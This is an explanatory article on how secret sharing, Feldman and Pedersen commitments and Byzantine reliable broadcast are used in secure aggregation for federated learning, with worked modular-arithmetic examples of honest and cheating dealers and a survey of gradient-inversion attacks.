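# Secret sharing and commitments in secure aggregation for federated learning: what they hide and what a dishonest dealer can still do

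## What federated learning sends and what secure aggregation is meant to hide

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners, who may be a few hospitals or banks, or millions of people with phones. Each participant, or *client*, trains on its own data and sends a central *server* only a *gradient*, a list of numbers that describes how the model should change.

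A gradient can reveal the data used to compute it. *Secure aggregation* protocols therefore let the server compute the sum of the clients' gradients without seeing any single one. These protocols often use *secret sharing*, which splits a secret into pieces for several parties to hold, and *commitments*, which fix a value without revealing it. Clients split the secrets themselves, and a client can do so dishonestly.

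### One training round

A model is a list of numbers called parameters, often millions of them. In each round of training, the server picks some clients and sends them the current parameters. Each client runs a small batch of its own examples through the model, measures the error, and works out which way and how strongly to move each parameter to reduce the error. The client sends the resulting list, called the gradient, back to the server, which averages the gradients it receives and adjusts the model by the average.

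In a common variant, the client takes many training steps and then sends its updated parameters instead of a gradient, which saves communication. Sending parameters hides little, because the server can approximate the gradient by comparing the new parameters with the old ones, as Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*.

Clients that are organisations usually stay available throughout training. With phones, only a fraction take part in any round, and a given phone may appear only once and may lose power or its connection partway through a round. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) focuses on phones, and its example is a keyboard that learns to predict the next word from people's text messages.

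### What a single gradient gives away

Bonawitz and colleagues note that, in the keyboard case, someone who inspects a user's latest update can sometimes learn individual words the user typed. Reconstructing training data from a gradient is called *gradient inversion*. An attacker can start from random data, compute the gradient it would produce, and keep adjusting the data until its gradient matches the one the client sent.

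For some models, algebra is enough to recover a training picture from the gradient. Suppose the model's first layer connects every input to every neuron, and each neuron outputs zero unless its input passes a threshold. If only one picture in the client's batch activates a certain neuron, the gradient for that neuron's weights is the picture multiplied by a number that is also an entry of the gradient. Dividing by that number gives back the picture exactly.

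*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) extends this trick. Once the server has recovered a picture, it can subtract that picture's contribution to the gradient. Some neurons that two pictures had activated are then left with the contribution of only one, so the division works for them too. From a single gradient over 128 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, the server recovered 94.7% of them on average, with their labels.

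The success rate fell to 17.5% at 256 photographs, and it was 1.7% for 128 handwritten digits from MNIST. The test network had two layers, with 1,000 neurons in the first, and random weights, so it was very different from a large model late in training. In one run with 256 pictures, five passes recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 pictures before the attack stalled. The attack recovered the unusual pictures first. If that pattern holds for medical or financial data, the people with the most distinctive records are the most exposed.

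Gradients can also leak text. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) reconstructed training sentences from gradients of language models with up to eight billion parameters. The method narrows down which words can have occurred, assembles candidate sentences, and then looks for the few whose gradients together best match the gradient the client sent. With 128 texts in the batch, it still recovered meaningful passages, though far from all of them.

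Researchers disagree about how much of this would work against a real deployment. Du, Hu and colleagues (2025) reviewed the attacks systematically in *SoK* and judged the threat to practical systems limited. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested the trial-and-error attack on modern image models and concluded that reconstruction "appears improbable", even from a gradient computed on a single picture. Fan and colleagues (2025) disagree. They argue that earlier attacks failed because the search stopped too early, since its blurry results had gradients further from the client's gradient than those of the true picture with heavy noise added. With a better search, they obtained faithful reconstructions under settings collected from published studies and industrial software.

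Part of the disagreement is about scope. Valadi and colleagues consider only images, and they leave out algebraic attacks and attackers who already have a good statistical picture of the clients' data. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi rely on a particular first layer that many image models lack. But the two sides contradict each other on the trial-and-error attack against images, and a hospital deciding whether to join a federation has no simple way to find out which is right about its own model. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded that the parameters each provider shared might expose sensitive information, and the pilot went no further.

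### Why every client becomes a dealer

To update the model, the server needs only the average of the clients' gradients, which it can compute from their sum. If it sees only the sum in the keyboard example, it learns that someone in the group typed a certain word but cannot tell who. The sum can still leak private data. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) recovered up to 80.2% of other clients' sentences exactly from the aggregate alone. Even so, revealing only the sum is far better than revealing each gradient separately.

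One way to reveal only a sum is to hide each gradient under a *mask*, a list of random numbers. Two clients agree on the same list, which one adds to its gradient and the other subtracts from its own. Each masked gradient looks like noise, but the masks cancel in the sum. If one client drops out, its partner's mask doesn't cancel, and the server gets a sum full of noise.

Bonawitz and colleagues solved this with secret sharing. Before sending its masked gradient, each client splits the secret behind its masks into *shares* and gives one to every other client. If the client later drops out, the server collects enough shares from the others to rebuild the secret and remove the leftover mask. The number of shares needed is the *threshold*, and anyone with fewer learns nothing about the secret.

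In secret sharing, the *dealer* is whoever splits a secret, so here every client is a dealer. The same holds when several servers, or *aggregators*, compute the sum. In *DisAgg* (2026), each client splits its update across a group of aggregators. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues, 2026), clients send masked gradients together with encrypted shares of the masks. One aggregator collects these and passes the shares on, while the clients remain "the actual dealers of their secrets".

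A dealer makes all the shares, and each recipient sees only its own. A single share looks like a random number whether or not it fits the others, so a recipient cannot tell from its share alone that the dealer has sent an invalid one. A commitment conceals a value from everyone else (it is *hiding*) and prevents whoever made it from changing the value later (it is *binding*). If the dealer commits to its secret and the commitment has the right mathematical form, recipients can check their shares against it. Some commitments can also be added together, so anyone can combine a hundred clients' commitments into one commitment to the sum of their values and check the server's announced sum against it.

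A commitment does not prove that the committed value is valid. It binds the dealer only if every recipient sees the same commitment, since a dealer who can send different commitments to different recipients is not held to a single value.

### Four separate promises

The designer of a secure aggregation protocol can promise four things:

- Privacy of inputs: nobody learns more about a client's gradient than the sum gives away.
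- Correctness of the sum: the announced result really is the sum of the gradients that the counted clients submitted.
- Availability of the sum: the result comes out even if some participants fail or obstruct.
- Good behaviour of the inputs: each gradient is an acceptable contribution, with numbers in the allowed range and no hidden aim of damaging the model.

Researchers call a participant *Byzantine* if it may break the rules, often without specifying which rules. Del Pozzo and colleagues classify these participants by what they attack. A privacy-Byzantine participant tries to learn someone else's gradient, and may pool information with others or tamper with shares of masks to do so. An integrity-Byzantine participant corrupts the computation, for instance with a malformed vector or a wrongly added share. A model-Byzantine client sends a well-formed gradient that sabotages training, which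 other researchers call *poisoning*. A fully Byzantine participant can do any of these things and can also attack availability by stopping halfway, leaving out messages, or *equivocating*, which means sending different versions of one message to different recipients.

A client acting as dealer can split a harmful gradient into consistent shares and commit to it honestly. Every check on the shares then passes and the sum is correct, but the model is still damaged. Catching this requires examining the gradient itself, which the protocol hides. One way around the problem is a *zero-knowledge proof*, in which the client shows that its hidden numbers meet some condition without revealing anything else about them. In 2017 Bonawitz and colleagues considered such proofs for checking that inputs lie in range, and found that even one would require more resources than their entire protocol.

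So they promised privacy against cheating participants, but not a correct result. They acknowledge that a malicious client can distort the sum with out-of-range numbers or inconsistent shares, and that one client sending malformed messages may cause so many others to abort that the round produces no sum. They expected to notice an obviously broken result and rerun the round with other clients, but a client that doubles its real values is much harder to notice.

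A system can also verify the aggregator's work without hiding the gradients from it. In the design described in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), the aggregator must prove that it applied the published aggregation rule to the complete set of inputs. Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs hide the gradients from the public and from other clients, but the aggregator sees every gradient in plain form. A description of such a system as "private" therefore needs to specify who cannot see the gradients. *PRoVeFL* (2026) describes combining private updates, resistance to Byzantine clients and a verifiable server as a significant challenge.

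### Curious parties, malicious parties and slow networks

An *honest-but-curious* party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A *malicious* party may deviate from the protocol in any way, and can learn much more. On 256 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's honest-but-curious server recovered 21.5%. A malicious server recovered 99.9% by using a batch of similar pictures to tamper with the model before sending it out.

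Parties can also *collude*, that is, combine what each of them has seen. As long as the colluders hold fewer shares than the threshold, they learn nothing from those shares. A higher threshold protects the inputs against more colluders, but the round then survives fewer dropouts, whether accidental or deliberate. With 300 clients in the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, a threshold of 151 is enough if the server may cheat but no client helps it, and the round survives 149 dropouts. If up to 99 clients may be working for the server, the threshold has to rise to 201, and the round survives only 99 dropouts.

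A protocol can assume different behaviour from different parties, and the assumption about the dealers is easy to overlook. Del Pozzo and colleagues allow just under a third of the aggregators to be fully Byzantine. They assume that the clients, which act as dealers, may crash but never send false values.

In a *synchronous* network, messages arrive within a known time limit, so once that time is up everybody knows that a silent sender has failed to send. Bonawitz and colleagues prove their results for this case and suggest that in practice the server would set a deadline and treat late clients as dropouts. An *asynchronous* network has no such limit. Messages from correct participants arrive eventually, but the others cannot tell whether a silent client has crashed, has a bad connection, or is stalling deliberately.

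Many systems make an intermediate assumption called *partial synchrony*. As the distributed-computing blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) describes it, message delays usually stay within a limit but may exceed it for a while, for example during an attack. Protocols for this setting never produce a wrong result, even when delays exceed the limit, but they are guaranteed to finish only once delays are back within it.

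If there is no limit on delays, the aggregators cannot wait for every client, because one stalling client could hold up the round forever. They have to proceed with the gradients that have arrived, which tends to favour clients with fast connections and gives their data too much influence on the model. Del Pozzo and colleagues counter this by having each aggregator pick, from the clients whose gradients have arrived, those it has included least often in earlier rounds.

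## 1979 to 1991: Shamir's shares and the commitments that check them

Bonawitz and colleagues had clients split the secrets behind their masks using a method from Adi Shamir's two-page article, *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979). Shamir began with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary locks, they need 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Shamir's method uses arithmetic instead, and each scientist carries one number no longer than the secret.

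Shamir's method works only if the dealer is honest. Over the next twelve years, cryptographers worked out how recipients can check shares from a dealer they do not trust.

### The secret as a point on a curve

In Shamir's scheme, the secret is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each participant gets one point on the line. Two participants can combine their points to find the line and the secret, but one participant cannot, because lines through a single point cross the axis at every height. To require three participants, Shamir uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. For a threshold of t participants, he uses a polynomial of degree t − 1.

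The dealer does all the arithmetic modulo a prime number p, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p. The prime has to be larger than both the secret and the number of participants. To share a secret s, the dealer draws t − 1 random numbers a₁, a₂ and so on, each between 0 and p − 1, and forms the polynomial

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹ (mod p).

Participant 1 receives f(1), participant 2 receives f(2), and so on. The value at zero is the secret, and nobody receives it.

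Any t participants can rebuild s by *interpolation*, finding the one polynomial of degree at most t − 1 that passes through their points. They need only its value at zero, which is a weighted sum of their shares. The weight for participant j is the product of l/(l − j) over all the other participants l in the group. Division modulo a prime is possible by anything except zero. Modulo 11, for example, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 6, because 2 · 6 = 12 leaves remainder 1.

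Suppose that t − 1 participants pool their shares. For every possible secret, exactly one polynomial passes through their points and has that secret as its value at zero. The dealer was equally likely to have drawn any of these polynomials, so the pooled shares reveal nothing about the secret, however much computing power the participants have.

The argument depends on modular arithmetic. With ordinary whole numbers and a threshold of two, participant 2 would hold s + 2a₁, which is even exactly when the secret s is even.

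Shamir also pointed out that the threshold lets a minority block reconstruction. If n participants hold shares, any n − t + 1 of them can do so by refusing to cooperate. This is useful for a company that wants several executives to approve each cheque.

### Adding secrets without seeing them

In an example with three participants, a threshold of two, and arithmetic modulo 11, client A has the secret 5, draws the random number 3, and uses the line 5 + 3x. Client B has the secret 4, draws 6, and uses the line 4 + 6x. Each participant then adds its two shares.

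| | Secret | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A: 5 + 3x | 5 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Client B: 4 + 6x | 4 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Sum: 9 + 9x | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Participants 1 and 2 would use the weights 2 and −1. From A's shares they would get 2 · 8 − 0 = 16, which is 5 modulo 11. Participant 1 alone knows only that A's line passes through 8 at x = 1. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 8, 5 with a slope of 3, or 10 with a slope of 9, and each of the other eight values also has one slope that fits.

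The added shares lie on the sum of the two clients' lines, so participants 1 and 2 can compute 2 · 7 − 5 = 9, which is 5 + 4, without anyone reconstructing the 5 or the 4. The prime must be larger than the largest possible sum, or the total wraps around and comes out too small.

Benaloh (1987) proved in *Secret Sharing Homomorphisms* that the added shares reveal nothing beyond the sum. Suppose participant 3 holds 3 from client A and 0 from client B, so its added share is 3, and it learns the total, 9. These two numbers determine the line 9 + 9x, so participant 3 learns nothing more when the others announce their added shares, 7 and 5. The proof also covers an attacker who starts with a good guess about a client's secret. If the attacker has fewer than t shares, those shares don't improve the guess beyond what the total alone allows.

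In the elections Benaloh had in mind, each voter splits a vote, 0 for no or 1 for yes, among several tellers. Each teller adds the shares it receives, and the tellers combine these sums into a tally. Some secure aggregation protocols use the same method, with gradients in place of votes. The method does not carry over directly to products, because multiplying two lines gives a parabola, which takes more shares to rebuild.

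### What one false share does

If client A cheats by sending participant 3 the value 4 instead of 3, participants 1 and 2 still rebuild 5, but participants 1 and 3 rebuild 10, and participants 2 and 3 rebuild 3. The error carries over to the sum, which comes out as 9, 3 or 7 depending on which two participants supply their shares, so client B's contribution is lost too, even though B did everything correctly.

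Participant 3 cannot spot the false share on its own. Comparing shares with participant 1 would defeat the purpose of splitting the secret, because any two shares are enough to rebuild it. If all three participants pooled their shares, they would see that the points do not lie on one line, but they still could not tell which share was false.

Recipients can also lie by submitting a wrong share when the group reconstructs the secret. Feldman (1987), in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing*, notes that the dealer can prevent this by authenticating each share, so that the others recognise a forgery. This does not protect against a dishonest dealer, who can authenticate bad shares too.

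### What "verifiable" means

In *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Achieving Simultaneity in the Presence of Faults*, Chor, Goldwasser and colleagues (1985) were the first to treat the dishonest dealer as a separate problem. With such a dealer, they wrote, "there is no secret to speak of", because nothing fixes its value in advance.

One aim of verifiable secret sharing was to flip a coin fairly over a network. Each participant picks a random bit, and the outcome depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even. If participants announce their bits in turn, the last one can decide the outcome. To prevent this, everyone can publish an encrypted bit first and decrypt it afterwards. A dishonest participant can still wait until the others have decrypted their bits, work out the outcome, and refuse to decrypt its own bit if it dislikes the result. If each participant also shares its bit verifiably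 at the start, refusing achieves nothing, because the others can rebuild the bit. The encrypted bit is a commitment, so the dealer, here the participant sharing the bit, cannot change it after publishing it.

The definition in Pedersen (1992), *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, which Torben Pedersen presented at a conference in 1991, has two requirements:

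- If the dealer and a recipient both follow the protocol, the recipient always accepts its share.
- Any two groups of t recipients who have accepted their shares rebuild the same secret, except with negligible probability.

Client A's shares 8, 0 and 4 violate the second requirement. Secrecy comes on top: fewer than t recipients should still learn nothing.

In the earliest protocols, the recipients had to question the dealer. In Chor and colleagues' protocol, each participant's work doubles with every additional cheat tolerated, so it is practical for only a few. Benaloh's version is simpler. The dealer publishes encrypted shares of the real polynomial and of, say, 100 random ones. The recipients choose some of the 100, and the dealer decrypts those. For each of the others, the dealer decrypts only its sum with the real polynomial, so the random polynomial hides the real one.

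Every polynomial the dealer decrypts must have degree at most t − 1. If the real polynomial has a higher degree, then for each of the 100 random polynomials, either the random polynomial or its sum with the real one also has too high a degree. The dealer avoids detection only by guessing in advance, for all 100, which of the two the recipients will ask for.

### Feldman's check

Feldman's scheme removed the need for questions and replies. Only the dealer has to send messages, so a dealer could share a secret with a whole nation.

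The check relies on powers of a fixed number g, computed modulo a large prime. Computing gᵃ from a is quick, even when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. Recovering a from gᵃ is the *discrete logarithm problem*, and cryptographers have relied for decades on it being infeasible. Because gᵃ · gᵇ = gᵃ⁺ᵇ, anyone can multiply the powers of two hidden numbers to get the power of their sum.

The dealer picks Shamir's polynomial as before and broadcasts a commitment to each of its coefficients: C₀ = g^s for the secret, C₁ = g^a₁ for the first random number, and so on. Participant i receives its share f(i) privately and checks that

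g^f(i) = C₀ · C₁^i · C₂^(i²) · … · Cₜ₋₁^(iᵗ⁻¹).

The right-hand side multiplies out to g raised to the committed polynomial's value at i, so the two sides agree if the share equals that value.

The example uses g = 2, with arithmetic on commitments done modulo 23. The powers of 2 are then 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1, and they repeat every eleven steps, so exponents can be reduced modulo 11, as the shares are. Client A's line is 5 + 3x, so it publishes 2⁵ = 9 and 2³ = 8. Participant 3 computes 9 · 8³, which is 8 modulo 23. The correct share, 3, passes because 2³ = 8, while the false share, 4, fails because 2⁴ = 16.

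Multiplying two clients' commitments gives commitments to the sum of their lines. Client B publishes 2⁴ = 16 and 2⁶ = 18 modulo 23. Multiplying the two clients' commitments in pairs gives 9 · 16 = 6 and 8 · 18 = 6 modulo 23. Since 2⁹ is also 6, these are commitments to the line 9 + 9x. Anyone can use them to check the added shares that the participants announce. Participant 3's added share s must satisfy 2ˢ = 6 · 6³ = 8 modulo 23, so it must be 3.

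Each exponent from 0 to 10 gives a different power, so client A cannot pass off its 9 as a commitment to anything except 5, however much computing power it has.

The secret has much weaker protection. Someone who sees the 9 can compute 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and so on until 2⁵ gives 9. That search is infeasible if the secret is a random 256-bit number, but finding a vote takes at most two attempts, and finding a gradient entry rounded to 16 bits takes at most 65,536. This kind of commitment is therefore suitable for a random mask key but not for a gradient.

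Feldman knew about the problem, and his 1987 scheme hides a short secret in the leading bits of a long random exponent and publishes g to the power of that exponent. Guessing the leading bits better than chance is as hard as computing the whole discrete logarithm. With a 1,000-bit prime, though, each sharing carries a secret of only about ten bits. The simplified version that many people now call Feldman's scheme publishes g^s directly, where s is the secret.

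### Pedersen's check

Binding and hiding each come in two strengths. A commitment scheme is *perfectly binding* if no commitment can be opened to two different values. It is *computationally binding* if some can, but no efficient algorithm can find two such openings, except with negligible probability. A scheme is *perfectly hiding* if the commitments to any two values have exactly the same probability distribution, and *computationally hiding* if no efficient algorithm can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing.

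As a commitment to s, g^s is perfectly binding but not even computationally hiding, because anyone given two candidate values can compute both powers and see which one matches. No scheme can be both perfectly binding and perfectly hiding, because if commitments to all values have the same distribution, every commitment has a valid opening to every value.

Pedersen chose perfect hiding. His commitment to s is

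C = g^s · h^r,

where r is a fresh random number and h is a second element of the same group of powers. Nobody may know which power of g equals h. Pedersen lets a trusted party choose h when the system starts, or lets the participants choose it together by a coin-flipping protocol. A dealer who could pick h alone could cheat.

In the group modulo 23, take h = 3. Client A commits to 5 with r = 2 and gets 2⁵ · 3² = 12. Committing to 0 with r = 4 also gives 12, since 2⁰ · 3⁴ = 12. Each of the eleven possible secrets has exactly one r that gives 12, so an outsider who sees the commitment has no reason to prefer any of them.

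The same numbers show why the commitment binds. Someone who can open a commitment both as s with r and as s′ with r′ can calculate the discrete logarithm of h:

log_g h = (s − s′) / (r′ − r).

Here the discrete logarithm is 5/2, which is 8 modulo 11, and 2⁸ = 3 modulo 23. A dealer who can open the same commitment to a different value has therefore solved the discrete logarithm problem.

To share a secret s, the dealer uses two polynomials, one with constant term s and a random one with constant term r. It commits to each pair of matching coefficients and sends each recipient one value from each polynomial. If client A's second line is 2 + 4x, its commitments are 12 and 4, and participant 3 receives the pair (3, 3). Participant 3 checks that 2³ · 3³ equals 12 · 4³ modulo 23, and both are 9. If A sends (4, 3) instead, the left side becomes 18 and participant 3 rejects the pair.

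The private messages are twice as long as in Shamir's scheme. In return, t − 1 recipients learn nothing about the secret, even if they have unlimited computing power and the secret is a single vote. Pedersen's commitments are also additive, so the shares and commitments of many clients can be combined as in Feldman's scheme.

Pedersen also proved that a scheme in which only the dealer sends messages cannot give both perfect secrecy and perfect protection against a cheating dealer. The example of Feldman's scheme shows why. Participant 1 holds 8 and can test all eleven possible values for participant 2's share against the public commitments. Only 0 passes, and 8 and 0 give the secret, 5. With realistic numbers, this search takes far too long for anyone but an attacker with unlimited time. If several values passed and led to different secrets, a dealer with unlimited time could find a wrong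 one and send it to participant 2.

Recipients can avoid this limit by communicating with each other. Tal Rabin and Michael Ben-Or's *Verifiable secret sharing and multiparty protocols with honest majority* (1989) gives a protocol whose secrecy depends on no computational assumption. Even a dealer with unlimited computing power has only a tiny probability of cheating successfully. The protocol requires that most participants are honest, that every pair can communicate privately, and that everyone can broadcast.

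If participant 3 reports that the share from client A failed its check, the others cannot tell which of the two is lying. In a protocol where several participants choose a secret jointly, Pedersen has each dealer sign every share, so that the recipient of a bad share can publish it with the signature as proof. Feldman and Pedersen also both assume that every recipient sees the same commitments, which a real network does not guarantee.

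*Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority* (2024) adapts Feldman's check to groups where most members may cheat. Most other work assumes an honest majority, because then a corrupt recipient cannot stop an honest dealer from sharing its value.

### If discrete logarithms become easy

Shor's algorithm, which needs a large quantum computer, computes discrete logarithms efficiently. It would leave Shamir's shares untouched, but it would damage both checks.

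Feldman's commitments would lose their secrecy if someone built a machine that could compute discrete logarithms. An attacker who had recorded g^s years earlier could then compute s. The version that hides the secret in the leading bits of the exponent would also fail, since the attacker could recover the whole exponent.

If someone learned the logarithm of h, Pedersen's commitments would stop binding. Past secrets would stay safe, because a recorded commitment fits every value. Past sharings would also stay consistent, because a dealer can cheat only if it knows the logarithm before it sends its last share. But a dealer who knew it could cheat in every later sharing with the same g and h. In the example, a dealer who knows that 3 = 2⁸ can send participant 3 the pair (4, 7). The check passes, because 2⁴ · 3⁷ is 9, and participants 1 and 3 rebuild 10 again.

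Chor and colleagues pointed out that when a dealer sends encrypted shares over a public network, the scheme is at most as secure as the encryption. An attacker who records the encrypted shares and later breaks the encryption can rebuild the secret, even if the dealer's commitment is perfectly hiding.

The size of the quantum computer needed depends on the group. Many systems use *elliptic curves*, groups made of points on a curve, which have given the same security as long primes with much shorter numbers. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives circuits that compute a discrete logarithm on a 256-bit curve with 1,200 error-corrected qubits and 90 million elementary operations of the most resource-intensive kind. It estimates that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could run them. No machine of that size exists yet. *Building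 Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof of the attack on P-256, a widely used curve, including its success probability and the resources it needs.

Attacks by ordinary computers have become a more urgent worry. In 1987 Feldman suggested elliptic curves because nobody knew a *subexponential* algorithm for their discrete logarithms, meaning one whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially with the length of the numbers. According to *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* (kjfriedo, 2026), a news item on the Czech site Root.cz, Akshima, Kiltz and colleagues in Bochum published a preprint with such an algorithm at the end of October 2026. A paper of 24 November gave a deterministic subexponential algorithm for discrete logarithms, and Kanno (2026), in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, asked whether it really breaks the signatures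 in common use. A subexponential algorithm can still take impossibly long on a 256-bit curve, so such results alone do not show whether those signatures are broken.

On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to *post-quantum* cryptography, which should resist quantum computers. In the announcement, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency mentions recent discoveries by AI companies that affect cryptography now in use.

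Cryptographers disagreed about what lay behind it. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. Valsorda had relied partly on the agency still accepting a larger curve and long RSA keys, but Hurst pointed out that its earlier guidance already specified both.

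Later reports support Valsorda. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The New York Times then reported that AI models had found a major vulnerability in elliptic-curve cryptography (Tangermann, 2026, *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption*). According to its sources, Anthropic had known since at least October, and OpenAI reproduced the finding in November.

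It is still unclear what resources an attack would need. Tsai quotes British officials who saw "no immediate threat" and Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who wrote that he had been briefed but could not yet give all the details. Until the details are public, designers have good reason to treat secrets behind Feldman commitments on 256-bit curves as exposed, and to worry that dealers using Pedersen commitments could cheat from now on.

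The recommended replacements, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, do not repair the checks. They provide key exchange and signatures, which can protect shares on their way to the recipients, but they are not commitments to polynomials. Both rest on problems about *lattices* (regular grids of points in many dimensions). On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on both that an internal version of its Claude model had found. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and three companion papers support the security of lattice cryptography.

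Cryptographers have built verifiable secret sharing on hash functions, which scramble data irreversibly. Its security doesn't depend on discrete logarithms being hard to compute. The dealer commits to each recipient's share with a hash and publishes a random combination of the secret polynomial and a masking polynomial. Recipients check their shares against this combination. But hash commitments can't be added together, so nobody can combine a hundred clients' commitments into one commitment to the sum of their secrets.

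### A consistent lie

Suppose client A's true number is 5, but it shares 7. It uses the line 7 + 3x, commits to it honestly, and sends every participant the correct point. All the checks pass, and the sum comes out two too high. Pedersen's definition of a correct share does not mention the true secret. He writes that no recipient knows anything about the secret during the check, and "therefore s could be whatever the dealer claims".

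In Benaloh's election the same trick would let one voter cast seven votes. He therefore requires each voter to prove interactively that the shares fit one vote and that this vote is 0 or 1. The extra proof is enough for an election because both permitted votes are harmless. A gradient has millions of entries, and a client can choose values that damage the model while keeping each one within the permitted range.

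## 1982 to 2002: Reliable broadcast and late or withheld shares

Feldman's and Pedersen's checks compare a share with the recipient's copy of the commitments, so they cannot detect a dealer who sends different commitments to different recipients.

Suppose client A sends participants 1 and 3 the commitments 9 and 8 for the line 5 + 3x, with the matching shares 8 and 3 respectively. It sends participant 2 the commitments 13 and 8 for the line 7 + 3x, with the matching share 2. Participant 2 accepts because 13 · 8² and 2² are both 4 modulo 23, and the other two also accept. But participants 1 and 3 rebuild the secret 5, participants 1 and 2 rebuild 3, and participants 2 and 3 rebuild 0.

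Participants can safely compare commitments, unlike shares, because commitments are public. But if participant 1 received the commitment 9 and participant 2 reports receiving 13, participant 1 cannot tell whether the dealer or participant 2 is lying.

### The Byzantine generals

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this difficulty in terms of an army. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants by messenger, and some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. In secret sharing, the commander corresponds to the dealer and the order to the dealer's list of commitments.

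Three generals cannot solve the problem if one of them is a traitor. Suppose lieutenant 1 receives the order to attack, and lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said to retreat. If lieutenant 2 is lying, lieutenant 1 has to attack, because a loyal commander ordered it. If the commander is the traitor and sent the lieutenants different orders, lieutenant 1 sees the same messages, so he attacks then too. By the same reasoning, lieutenant 2 retreats, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

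With four generals and at most one traitor, each of the three lieutenants passes on the order he received, then follows the majority of the three versions he has, or retreats if there is no majority. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, the other two still see two correct versions out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they hold the same three versions and reach the same decision.

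The army needs at least 3f + 1 generals to withstand f traitors. If six generals could cope with two traitors, for example, then three generals could each play the part of two of the six and cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues proved that the same bound holds for approximate agreement, where the lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of each other.

Unforgeable signatures remove the bound, because a lieutenant can then prove what the commander told him. If the commander signs two different orders, the loyal generals who see both can tell that he is a traitor. The loyal generals can then reach agreement however many traitors there are, provided they can also detect when a message has not arrived.

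If messages can take any length of time, tolerating f dishonest participants again requires at least 3f + 1 participants in total, even with signatures. Castro and Liskov (1999) explain why in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*. Of n participants, f may never answer, so the others have to act on n − f answers. The silent ones may be honest but slow, in which case f of those answers come from dishonest participants. The honest answers outnumber the false ones only if n − 2f is greater than f, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

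### Reliable broadcast

Gabriel Bracha presented a protocol in 1984 that makes all honest participants accept the same message without signatures or time limits. He published the full version in *Asynchronous Byzantine Agreement Protocols* (Bracha, 1987). Decentralized Thoughts' *Living with Asynchrony* (2020) sets it out in a few lines of code. With four participants, of whom the dealer is one and at most one is faulty, it works as follows:

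1. The dealer sends its message to everyone.
2. Each participant *echoes* the first version it receives from the dealer, by sending it to everyone. It never echoes another version.
3. A participant that receives three echoes of the same version sends everyone a *vote* for it. A participant also votes for a version if it receives two votes for it.
4. A participant that receives three votes for the same version accepts it.

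In general, a participant votes after receiving n − f echoes or f + 1 votes, and accepts after receiving n − f votes.

Any two groups of three out of four participants share at least two members. At most one of the shared members is faulty, so at least one is honest and echoes only one version. Two versions therefore cannot both collect three echoes. This argument, called *quorum intersection*, holds whenever n is at least 3f + 1, because two groups of n − f then share at least f + 1 members.

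Suppose client A is the fourth participant and sends its two sets of commitments as before. Participants 1 and 3 echo the set that begins with 9, and participant 2 echoes the set that begins with 13. A can add its own echo to either set, but only the set that begins with 9 can reach three echoes.

If A then sends nothing more, nobody votes or accepts anything. If A instead echoes the 9 to participant 1, participant 1 votes for it. If A also sends participant 3 a vote for the 9, participant 3 has two votes and adds its own. Participant 2 now receives votes from participants 1 and 3, so it votes for the 9 as well, although it had echoed the 13. All three honest participants accept the 9. Participant 2's share then fails the check against the agreed commitments, because 9 · 8² is 1 and 2² is 4.

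The votes are necessary because A could send the third echo to participant 1 alone. If three echoes were enough to accept, participant 1 would accept while the others waited forever. When a participant has three votes, at least two came from honest participants, who sent them to everyone. Those two votes will get every other honest participant to vote, so they all eventually accept, a property called *totality*.

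Every echo and every vote contains the whole message, so 100 participants send each other about 20,000 copies. Later protocols reduce the traffic by sending short coded fragments of the message instead.

### Practical Byzantine fault tolerance

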